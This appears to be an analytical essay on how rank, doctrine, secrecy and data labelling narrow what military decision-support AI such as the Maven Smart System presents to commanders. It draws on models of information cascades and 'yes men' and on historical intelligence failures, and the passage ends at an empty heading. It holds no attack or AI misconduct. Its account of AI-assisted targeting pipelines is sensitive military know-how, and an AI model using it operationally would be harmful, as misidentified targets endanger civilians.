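# Epistemic narrowing in military decision-support AI: how rank, doctrine and secrecy shape what the systems know

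## What military decision-support AI does and where its information comes from

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a human who makes the decision. Air-defence computers did similar work in the 1950s. Today's systems add machine learning. Some models find vehicles in satellite pictures, while large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions and draft documents. Commanders and their staffs use these systems to sort intelligence, pick out possible targets and compare plans.

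Much of the information in a military decision-support system passed through people first. An analyst chose what to write down, and a supervisor approved or changed it. Some office designated one database as the official one, and security rules determined who could read it. Information drops out at each step. Most of it is unimportant, but the concern behind the phrase "epistemic narrowing" is that the commander sometimes never sees an important source, doubt or rival explanation that the institution had. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from officials who run these systems or from the company that sells the main one.

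### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's flagship software for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Project Maven is the wider programme and the Smart System is one of its products, but press coverage tends to call both Maven.

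The Maven Smart System has spread fast. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every combatant command (the headquarters that direct American operations in a theatre) had it by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Army plans to teach it in the core course for its mid-career officers (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). NATO allies use it too, and Poland signed its own contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

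The oldest part is image recognition. Computer-vision models scan drone video and satellite imagery for objects such as vehicles or ships, and the system draws a yellow box on the user's screen around each possible target. The models learned to do this from examples that people had labelled. The training set contained at least four million images, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. Analysts are still responsible for checking the marked objects.

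The boxes appear on a map that combines them with data from other sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme. CSIS adds that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, also lists troop records, logistics and supply-chain status.

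In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user selects a detected target on the map, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, listing the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user orders the strike on the same screen and then watches the result. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has taken over the work of "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

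LLMs were added last. They let an analyst type a question in plain English instead of using menus, and they can summarise thousands of detections or suggest courses of action. One tool answers questions about documents the user uploads, and another lets staff build assistants supplied with their organisation's own information. Accounts differ on how much LLMs matter to targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* described the LLM as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that did not itself recommend targets, whereas an anonymous official told Manson that LLMs had made targeting five times faster. Both could be right. Even an interface that doesn't recommend targets determines which reports a busy officer hears about when it condenses forty of them into a paragraph.

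### Who supplies the models

Palantir integrates Maven, but the language models in it come from other companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that all of Maven had moved off Anthropic's models, which the department had excluded as a supply-chain risk, and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He was describing the whole department, so his list does not settle whether Google's or Nvidia's models run in Maven (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir does sell government agencies a way, launched in June, to run Nemotron on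 computers cut off from outside networks and train it on their own data (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*).

The image models come from a different source, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and took on their production in 2022. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how an Army corps developed Maven through a series of exercises, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on the system as contractors.

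Changing the supplier of an LLM changes the general knowledge and tendencies that the model brings from its training text, but not the military's own records. Those records probably affect what a commander sees more than the choice of model does.

### One observation in six stages

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry parked beside a grain depot, with a long cylindrical load under a tarpaulin. The lorry might be a missile launcher, or it might be carrying irrigation pipe.

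The first stage is collection, where someone chooses to send a drone to one depot and not another. The recordings may also go unwatched. CSIS notes that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed their footage.

Suppose an analyst does look, perhaps because a yellow box drew her attention. In the second stage, she records a "probable missile launcher" with a time and a place. She grew up on a farm and thinks the load sits oddly for a missile. Whether that thought goes into the record depends on how much time she has, whether the form has a space for it, and what she expects her supervisor to do with it. The form is increasingly software. In June the Marine Corps extended its use of Maven with an AI tool for operational reporting (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*).

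Other people then review what she wrote. In American intelligence agencies, a finished assessment normally goes to a senior analyst or branch chief, who checks the sources and reasoning and may send it back. Offices that cover the same subject can object or ask for different wording, in a step called coordination, and a more senior manager releases the result. Under the intelligence community's written standards, analysts should express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternatives. A short report from a live video feed gets much less review, perhaps a few minutes from one supervisor. In both cases, the people who can change the text usually outrank the analyst who viewed the imagery.

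Doctrine, an armed force's official written guidance on how to plan and fight, also shapes the record. American doctrine fills many joint publications and service manuals, which set out the steps and vocabulary of planning and tell staffs to model how an enemy normally deploys. Officers treat it as authoritative, though a commander may depart from it when circumstances require. It gives a common language to people from different units who have never met, which helps in a crisis. It also makes an observation that fits a known pattern easier to write up than one that doesn't. Software can give doctrine more influence than a manual does. Probasco describes Maven as a way to decide faster under accepted Army doctrine and decision workflow, so the steps on the screen follow doctrine.

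At the third stage the report is entered in an authoritative database, the record an institution has designated as official for a purpose such as listing targets. In the process Defense One describes, an intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. The lorry is now a row with a category, a position and a date. A row can remain unchanged after the facts change, as one apparently did before the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

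Secrecy rules determine who can read the row. American officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance is the government's judgement that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. The person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that someone with authority over the information has determined that the person's job requires it. Compartments restrict access further, often to protect a particular source or technique, and even an officer with a Top Secret clearance cannot read a compartment's reports without being formally admitted to it. Maven follows these divisions. Marines get accounts only on the networks they have permission to use, and the software can restrict data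 by role or clearance, so two officers looking at the same part of a map may see different information.

The fourth stage is training, retrieval or both. In training, the picture of the lorry joins a set of labelled examples, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The label "launcher" omits the possibility that the picture shows irrigation pipe. Retrieval means looking up stored documents and passing them to an LLM when it answers a question. This can preserve the analyst's doubt if she wrote it down and the search finds it. Correcting a document affects the next answer that draws on it, but correcting a label has no effect until someone retrains the model. Retraining on secret material may take a while. The department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and Mazol named secure computing power as one of its biggest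 challenges, according to Harper.

The fifth step is ranking and display. The screen marks the lorry with a yellow box, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue ones. A planner who asks for launchers within fifty kilometres receives a ranked list that includes the lorry. Neither the colour of the box nor the lorry's place on the list shows that the only person who studied the footage was unsure. A well-designed screen could show her doubt with a confidence score or a link to her comment, and some may, but the public demonstrations concentrate on speed.

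The decision is the last step. According to Defense One, a specialist matches the target to a munition, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, one directorate turns the database into a war plan and another issues the orders. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. Any of these people could ask for the original video or ring the analyst, but they may not have time. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, according to the Pentagon's AI chief. Maven can also store the damage assessment afterwards, so the strike on the lorry can produce a new record.

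Nobody in this story suppressed the irrigation-pipe theory. It fell out somewhere between the analyst's head and the label.

### What epistemic narrowing means

Epistemic narrowing is a reduction, from any cause, in the range of sources, judgements and hypotheses that feed into a decision, compared with what the institution already holds or could readily obtain. The term is not standard in military doctrine, intelligence studies or machine learning, though those fields have older words for some of the causes, such as groupthink, confirmation bias and "stovepiping" (passing information up separate channels that never meet).

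The comparison in the definition separates unavoidable ignorance from ignorance of something the institution's own staff knew or suspected. If no sensor covered the depot and none could have, the commander's ignorance was unavoidable. The analyst's doubt could have reached the commander, because the analyst worked for the same institution.

Ordinary filtering also discards information, and no system could run without it. A detector that skips ten hours of empty sea has removed nothing relevant to a decision. As a rough test, if the discarded item would give a competent commander reason to consider another explanation or trust a source less, the filter has narrowed her view. The result can depend on the user's task. A filter tuned to vehicles will drop footage of families walking to a depot to buy flour. Someone counting lorries does not need that footage, but it is some of the most important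 on the tape for someone deciding whether to bomb the building.

Random error is a separate problem. One analyst misreads a blurred image as a launcher and the next misreads a similar image the other way. More looks help, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose *n* people each estimate some quantity, such as the number of launchers in a district. Each makes an independent error with variance σ², and all of them share a bias *b*. The expected squared error of their average is then

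*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Adding estimates reduces the errors particular to each one but not the error they all share. If every estimate relies on the same mistaken database entry, a hundred more that rely on it will make the combined result more consistent but no closer to the truth. Narrowing tends to produce shared errors, and agreement among the sources will then look like confirmation. Exposing these errors takes information from outside those sources. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they had some way to judge the algorithm's output other than the output itself.

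### The case that AI widens the view

Many people who build and use these systems would say that they widen the range of hypotheses analysts consider. Before Maven, the main limit was how much imagery people had time to look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery, and the military collects far more than Maxar does. Analysts can't form hypotheses from images they never see, so even a mediocre detector helps if it can flag some of them for a person to check.

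A similar argument supports merging feeds. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Some carried printouts between terminals in different places. Analysts who get that time back can use it to consider a second explanation as well as the first. According to Lawfare, an earlier Palantir system that Cukor helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011 combined data from different sources and showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Each raid was presumably in somebody's records, but the pattern became visible only when those records were brought together, and it raised the question of whether the raids were achieving anything.

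Maven has also widened access to satellite data. Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy way to reach it before, as Probasco explains, and they now share a picture that was once limited to specialists. An LLM-powered library of disclosure rules could speed up the clearing of intelligence for allies, whose analysts may well disagree with American ones. A single map can show no-strike sites and civilian populations alongside the targets. A detector also marks a vehicle even if its location contradicts the general's theory of where the enemy is, whereas a junior officer might not report it.

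This case is strong, and probably right about collection and access, but it is weaker on judgement. The figures that officials and Palantir publish measure speed and labour. Using Maven, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that could draw on more than 2,000 staff. Sankar says that one person can now plan a thousand strikes in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks. These are large gains in output, but they also leave fewer people in a position to say that the load looks like pipe. No published figure shows how many rival explanations reached the commander before and after the change. A count of 179 feeds also doesn't show how many independent views they contain, since several may take a building's identity from the same database entry.

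The Afghan example, the most direct evidence of widening, came from merging records, several years before Project Maven began to apply AI to drone video. Detection is what AI has clearly added since then. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today". People still have to judge what the lorry is doing at the depot, and most of them will work from what the first analyst wrote down.

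## How rank and review shape what analysts record

An analyst's doubt can disappear long before any model is involved. She may leave it out herself, or her supervisor may cut it. Other offices may drop it when they negotiate a common text, and if it survives that, it may end up in a footnote.

Self-censorship is hard to study because it leaves no earlier draft to compare with the final one. The Intercept (2024) quotes the intelligence scholar John Gentry on "politicization by omission", in which analysts drop a topic from a routine update because their superiors won't like the results. Much of it is probably ordinary tact. An analyst whose branch chief has struck out three of her speculative remarks this month is unlikely to write a fourth.

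Supervisors mostly edit for good reasons. They remove claims that the evidence doesn't support, and commanders would soon stop reading reports that included every hunch. But a baseless hunch and an early correct observation can look the same in a report, and the supervisor usually hasn't seen the footage.

Coordination between agencies also involves bargaining. A National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal product of the American intelligence agencies, represents all of them, so their representatives go through the draft together and look for wording that everyone can sign. If one agency thinks an enemy has 100 launchers and another thinks 300, both can sign "at least 100" because it is true on either view, but readers won't see that the agencies disagree.

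An agency that won't sign can "take a footnote", which records its dissent in the document. An analyst who disagrees with her own agency does not have that right, and can do little beyond appealing to a manager or complaining to an ombudsman or inspector general. When ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, surveyed analysts in 2021–22, 37 percent across the community did not know what their own organisation's ombudsman for analysis does.

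### The "yes men" model

Conformity can arise without timid analysts or vain bosses. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, derived it from a sensible manager's attempt to make an employee work hard.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* models a boss who wants to know some quantity, which in a military setting could be the number of launchers in a district. An analyst studies the question and produces an estimate, which is more accurate the harder she works. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own and can't observe her effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can check her work only against his own estimate, so he rewards her for coming close to it.

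This works well as long as the analyst has no idea what the boss thinks. Her best guess at his figure is then simply her best guess at the truth, since his estimate is the truth plus some noise. She reports honestly, and hard work pays because it brings her closer to *X* and so, on average, to *B*. Now let her pick up a hint *h* about his view, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. The report that minimises her expected squared distance from his figure is

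*r* = E[*B* | *S*, *h*],

which is her best guess at what he believes, given her own evidence and the hint. If she thinks there are 40 launchers and gathers that he thinks there are about 20, she will report something in between. If she knows his figure exactly, she will report 20, and he will take his own opinion for independent confirmation.

The boss could stop rewarding agreement, but then the analyst has less reason to work hard. Prendergast showed that an organisation may still do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. He also predicted more centralised decisions, because there is less point in consulting people who repeat the boss's opinion.

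Scoring analysts against what happened would solve much of the problem. But Mandel and Barnes (2014) point out in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that intelligence agencies seldom track the outcomes of the events they forecast, and that many analysts resist attaching numbers to their judgements. Some questions also never get a clear answer. For example, a missile strike on the lorry may leave nothing identifiable as a launcher or as pipe.

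### Information cascades

In Prendergast's model the analyst shades her report because she wants a good evaluation. People can also conform when each wants only to be right. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analysed people who decide one after another, each with some private evidence, and who can see what earlier people chose. A cascade begins when it becomes rational for someone to ignore her own evidence and follow the others.

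In a simple example, 15 analysts must say whether the lorry carries a launcher or pipe. The two answers are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Each analyst sees different evidence and, working alone, would be right 70 percent of the time. They speak in turn and give only their conclusions. An analyst who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced relies on her own evidence.

The first analyst reports what her evidence suggests. The second does too, because if his evidence conflicts with hers, the two cancel out and he follows his own. Both reports are therefore informative. If both analysts report "launcher", the third does the same even if her own evidence points to a pipe, because she can infer two equally reliable pieces of evidence against her one. The fourth analyst knows that the third would have said "launcher" whatever she had seen, so he learns nothing from her report.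 If his evidence points to a pipe, he is also outnumbered two to one, so he says "launcher", as does everyone after him.

If the first two disagree, their statements cancel out and the third analyst starts afresh. We can therefore take the analysts in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. A split only postpones the matter, so the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

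0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.16.

If the 15 analysts had written down their answers separately and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 5 percent of the time. Speaking in turn makes the group three times as likely to be wrong, although nobody lied or feared anyone. (Bikhchandani and colleagues had people toss a coin when the evidence balanced, which makes the second statement less informative. By their formula the error is then about 25 percent.)

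The commander may also give the analysts' agreement far too much weight. Fifteen analysts who independently said "launcher" would justify odds of more than 300,000 to one. If the first pair started a cascade, the odds are 49 to 9, or a little over five to one, however many people join it.

The model assumes that people learn only each other's conclusions. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if people could also see each other's evidence, they would pool every new observation, and a long enough run of contrary ones would change the group's mind. Analysts do show each other pictures and argue about them. Georg Weizsäcker, who pooled 13 experiments in 2010, also found that laboratory subjects stick to their own evidence more often than the theory predicts. Cascades should therefore be weakest among colleagues looking at the footage together, and strongest where people receive only each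 other's conclusions through a form or a database.

The two theories predict that different things will end agreement. A cascade is fragile because everyone in it knows, or could work out, that it depends on very little evidence, so one new fact that everybody can see may end it. Agreement that depends on a boss's favour can survive new facts as long as the boss does not change his mind.

### When juniors speak first

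Meetings often begin with the most senior person's view, which is close to the worst arrangement in the cascade model. Suppose the 15 analysts have a chief who is right 75 percent of the time, slightly more often than the rest. If he speaks first, the second analyst follows him even when her own evidence disagrees, because hers is weaker. Everyone else follows him too, so the group is wrong 25 percent of the time, as often as the chief would be alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the later speakers would be better off if the first were slightly less accurate than the others, because the second person would then use her own evidence.

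If the chief speaks last, the error falls back to about 16 percent. The juniors no longer defer to him, but they can still start a cascade among themselves, and he will usually join it. His own evidence would outweigh two agreeing juniors only if he were right more than about 84 percent of the time.

The Talmud applies the juniors-first rule to capital cases, in which the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin gave their opinions before the chief. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, tested the rule in a model of experts who want to appear well informed, which perhaps better resembles an office. The rule helped only under special conditions. If the best expert speaks early, weaker ones don't dare to disagree. But if several juniors open by agreeing with each other, a senior expert with contrary evidence may be unable to report it credibly. With five or more experts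 of nearly equal reputation, no speaking order gets them to reveal everything they know. Having everyone report simultaneously sometimes works better than any order.

Speaking first also helps a junior in the yes-men model, because she can't match a view she hasn't heard. It helps little if the boss's opinion is already common knowledge.

### The enemy count in Vietnam, 1967

In August 1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, read captured documents that put the guerrillas and militia in one South Vietnamese province at about 50,000. The American military's official count, the order of battle, listed about 4,500. Adams worked through more documents and concluded that the national total might be close to 600,000, about twice the official figure.

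The dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam peaked in the summer of 1967, when the agencies were drafting a joint estimate. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), Harold Ford's history for the CIA, reproduces much of the cable traffic. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander in Vietnam, objected to a total above 400,000 because the command had been "projecting an image of success" and the press would draw a gloomy conclusion. In September George Carver, who led the CIA's delegation in Saigon, cabled that General William Westmoreland had apparently given what amounted to an order to keep the total below 300,000.

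Carver then agreed to leave the part-time village militia out of the total. The estimate the CIA's director signed in November put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000. The document still mentioned the militia, but only in the text, where readers would not add them to the total.

The officers argued, with some reason, that militia didn't belong on a list of combat units, since many were old men, women or boys with few weapons. Adams replied that the militia laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans. Analysts could have settled the dispute by reporting two totals, each with its own definition. Abrams's cable is damaging because it shows that he was worried about how the number would look. It is much less clear that a higher count would have warned anyone of the Tet Offensive, which began in January 1968, since a total doesn't show when an attack will come. After Tet, the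 CIA went back to higher figures.

Adams had no way of recording his dissent in the estimate. The CIA had agreed to the number, and he worked for the CIA.

### The Iraq weapons estimate, 2002

The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the agencies wrote in about three weeks, did record dissent. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and cited its purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the case compelling. The Energy Department, whose staff included the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it agreed on other grounds that the programme had restarted. Air Force intelligence, which had expertise in drones, doubted that Iraq was building its small drones to spread germs.

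The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report traced what happened to these objections. In the rush to finish, the State Department's warning that reports of Iraq seeking African uranium were "highly dubious" accidentally ended up in a box about the aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. Congressional aides later told the Washington Post that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary.

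The public version left out more of the disagreement. Its editors wrote that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges while "some" did not, without saying that the "some" included the people who understood centrifuges best. They also omitted the Air Force's objection. The committee found that analysts built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the earlier doubts forward, which it called layering. This resembles a cascade, and it can happen without a meeting because each analyst can read the previous one's conclusion in a file.

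The only American intelligence officer who had met the informant code-named Curveball doubted his reliability, but those doubts never made it into even a footnote. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories came largely from Curveball. In February 2003, the day before the secretary of state was to use Curveball's claims at the United Nations, the officer wrote to a CIA official about his doubts. The official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

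Neither the committee nor the 2005 presidential commission found that politicians had pressured analysts into changing their judgements, but the commission described an environment that discouraged scepticism about the accepted view. Better treatment of the dissents would not have corrected the whole estimate, because even the dissenting agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

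### Warnings before 7 October 2023

More than a year before Hamas attacked southern Israel, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a very similar assault, a document of about 40 pages code-named Jericho Wall. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, reported that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She replied that it was a plan to start a war. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman published the exchange in the New York Times that November.

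Young conscripts who watched the border fence on camera, nearly all of them women, had spent months reporting unusual training and digging. Survivors and their families have told reporters that commanders brushed the reports aside. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that military intelligence had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a large war, and had dismissed the attack plan as unrealistic.

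Here the warnings were in the record. A senior officer read the analyst's emails but gave more weight to a belief that his superiors shared. Hindsight may make this look worse than it was, since border units send in many warnings that come to nothing and nobody publishes those. But Bergman and Goldman described the analyst as a veteran, so she may well have known more about this subject than the senior officer did.

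### Central Command and Islamic State

In 2015 more than 50 analysts at US Central Command supported complaints that their superiors were making the war against Islamic State look better than it was. They said leaders of the command's intelligence directorate persistently tried to play down or alter reports that questioned the campaign, according to BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*. The Pentagon's inspector general investigated and concluded in 2017 that the leaders had not distorted intelligence systematically or intentionally.

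The inspector general did find that supervisors had kept out intelligence that operators had not confirmed, when they could have included it with a caveat. The operators were running the campaign, so this habit gave one side of the argument a veto over what was included. He also believed that some analysts had censored themselves by not submitting assessments that conflicted with a story they felt sure their leaders wanted to protect.

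This is a variant of the yes-men model in which the analysts only had to believe that their boss wanted agreement, whether or not he did. An investigator who looks for orders or altered drafts will find little, because the missing assessments were never written.

It is unclear how common this was. The Intercept, drawing on a RAND study, reports that over 65 percent of Central Command's respondents in a 2015 survey believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis because of editorial disagreement, politics or a mismatch with the existing line. A Republican task force in the House of Representatives reported a figure of 40 percent for attempts at distortion or suppression over the previous year. The two figures probably measure different things. Editorial disagreement is also a broad category that includes the ordinary disagreements writers have with editors.

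### The dismissal of the Defense Intelligence Agency's director

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's programme. In a preliminary assessment that soon leaked, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, thought the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months. Trump rejected the finding. On 22 August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, as Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reported.

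The official account said only that Kruse "will no longer serve as DIA Director". Task & Purpose, citing the Washington Post, reports that the only reason given was a "loss of confidence". No official has publicly tied the dismissal to the assessment. Hegseth fired two admirals on the same day and had removed many other senior officers that year, also without explanation, so the assessment may not have been the reason, or may have been one of several. The leak could have angered him as much as the finding did. The administration also had some grounds for disputing the finding, since the assessment was early and the CIA's director said within days that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

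Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who helps oversee the agencies, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test" (*Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, 2025). Representative Jim Himes, another Democrat with an oversight role, said that without an explanation people could only assume a political motive.

The true reason for the firing may matter less to the analysts who remained than the order of events they saw. The president had publicly stated his view before their agency's differing assessment came out, and two months later the agency's director was fired. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings like this one and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching the intelligence workforce to keep quiet.

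Evidence that it has worked is suggestive and comes mostly from anonymous sources. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders did not ask the DIA for the usual in-depth damage review after an American strike hit a school in Minab in 2026. One of Cohen's sources said leaders did not want a repeat of the 2025 assessment, but a US official said an independent investigation had replaced the review. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes an Atlantic report that the share of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The Atlantic relied on people who described the CIA ombudsman's annual survey. The agency hasn't published the results, and it isn't clear how many employees answered.

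The administration makes the opposite charge. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 finished reports retracted or substantially revised because, in his view, they fell short of professional standards and were not independent of politics (CIA, 2026). A presidential advisory board had picked them from hundreds of reports. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examined one of them, on women in white supremacist violence, and judged its analysis strong. Whoever is right, withdrawing a report years later also shows its author's colleagues which subjects are risky.

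### Whether senior analysts are more accurate

The influence of rank would matter less if senior analysts were usually right. Promotion is supposed to select for skill, and an experienced analyst has seen many more lorries than a junior has. If she overrules a junior who often mistakes lorries for launchers, the commander is better off. A fair test of whether senior analysts are more accurate needs many recorded forecasts. Few agencies keep them, but the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit did.

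Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 of the unit's analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa. Each forecast had a numerical probability, and outside experts checked what had happened. The forecasts were very accurate, with 94 percent on the correct side of 50 percent.

Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Mandel and Barnes measured this as the chance that an event that occurred had been given a higher probability than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and juniors 0.909, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). Seniors therefore ranked about 5 percent of such pairs wrongly, compared with about 9 percent for juniors. This difference is the best evidence for deferring to experience.

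Experience made no detectable difference to analysts' confidence. Both the more and the less experienced analysts were underconfident, giving likely events probabilities that were too low and unlikely events probabilities that were too high. They were more underconfident about the subjects that mattered most to policymakers, which suggests that analysts hedge more when a subject is important to their readers.

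The comparison has weaknesses. Only seven of the 15 analysts counted as senior, and two of those had started the period as juniors, so a couple of gifted people could account for much of the gap. The significance test treats forecasts as independent even when the same person made hundreds of them. Managers also reviewed the forecasts before release, so the juniors' score includes some of their seniors' judgement, and the true gap might be wider than the data show. However, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found no benefit from experience in his long study of political experts, though his experts forecast anonymously and had less to lose. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), confirmed the Canadians' general skill on 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". Another 1,609 could not be scored, largely because their language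 was too imprecise.

If the advantage is real, a senior analyst's view should get more weight, and the amount depends on how often she is right. If her errors are independent of other people's, the ideal weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A senior who is right 80 percent of the time then counts for about 1.6 juniors who are right 70 percent of the time. She should prevail over one junior who disagrees with her, but two juniors who separately reach the opposite conclusion should narrowly outweigh her, because in such cases the juniors would be right about 58 percent of the time. A review chain that replaces the juniors' answers with the senior's loses that information, as does a training set that keeps only the senior's label.

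The Canadian result is also about experience, measured mostly as years spent analysing, rather than rank. A general or a branch chief may have spent those years managing, or working on another part of the world. In 2002 the centrifuge specialists were in the minority on the tubes, and in 2023 the colonel outranked an analyst who had studied the plan. In both cases, the people with the most relevant knowledge lacked the authority to decide which view the institution would act on, so neither is a reason to distrust experienced analysts.

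## How labels and doctrine become what a model learns

Each training example for an image model pairs a picture with a label, usually from a fixed list. Language models learn from longer texts, which for military models are often official manuals. People settle most of their arguments about what a picture shows or what a manual should say before training starts, so the model learns from their decisions, usually without access to the arguments.

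### How several opinions become one label

To label overhead imagery, an annotator typically draws a box or outline around an object and picks a category for it. Maven's computer-vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling", according to NGA, the geospatial agency that produces them. In September 2025 the agency awarded the start-up Enabled Intelligence a seven-year labelling contract worth up to $708 million (Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). A one-year contract with Scale AI the previous summer was worth $24 million (NGA's *Contract Announcements*).

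Civilian datasets show more clearly how annotators settle disagreements. For *xView* (2018), a public collection of overhead images, workers checked the boxes others had drawn around objects, and supervisors looked for missing or invalid ones. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled a sample of each batch. A batch passed if it contained at least 95 percent of the experts' objects and if at least 75 percent of its boxes matched theirs. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but it treats the experts' labels as correct by definition, so a worker who spotted a vehicle they had missed lowered her batch's score.

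Adjudication goes further by having a senior reviewer or a panel decide disputed labels. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, followed 74,128 labels of buildings in disaster areas through two such reviews. The 187 annotators, nearly all school pupils, graded the damage, then a single reviewer checked each image and a committee made the final decision. For satellite images, the committee's labels differed from 37 percent of the annotators' original labels and from 21 percent of those that had passed the single reviewer. For drone images, which show about ten times as much detail, the committee's labels differed from 7 percent of those that had passed the single reviewer.

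Nobody inspected the buildings on the ground, so these revisions don't prove that the earlier labels were wrong. The committee kept 77 percent of the reviewer's changes to satellite labels, and most of its revisions were to labels he had left alone. A lone reviewer's approval may therefore mean only that he noticed nothing wrong, and a military database that records "reviewed" beside a label would not distinguish this from a careful check.

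Software resolves some labeling disagreements without human review. The image tiles often cut a building in two, and if the pieces received different damage grades, the software kept the more severe one. That may be a reasonable default after a hurricane. A similar default in a targeting dataset, such as recording any building as military if one annotator thought it was, would resolve thousands of disagreements without anyone noticing them.

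### Counting votes

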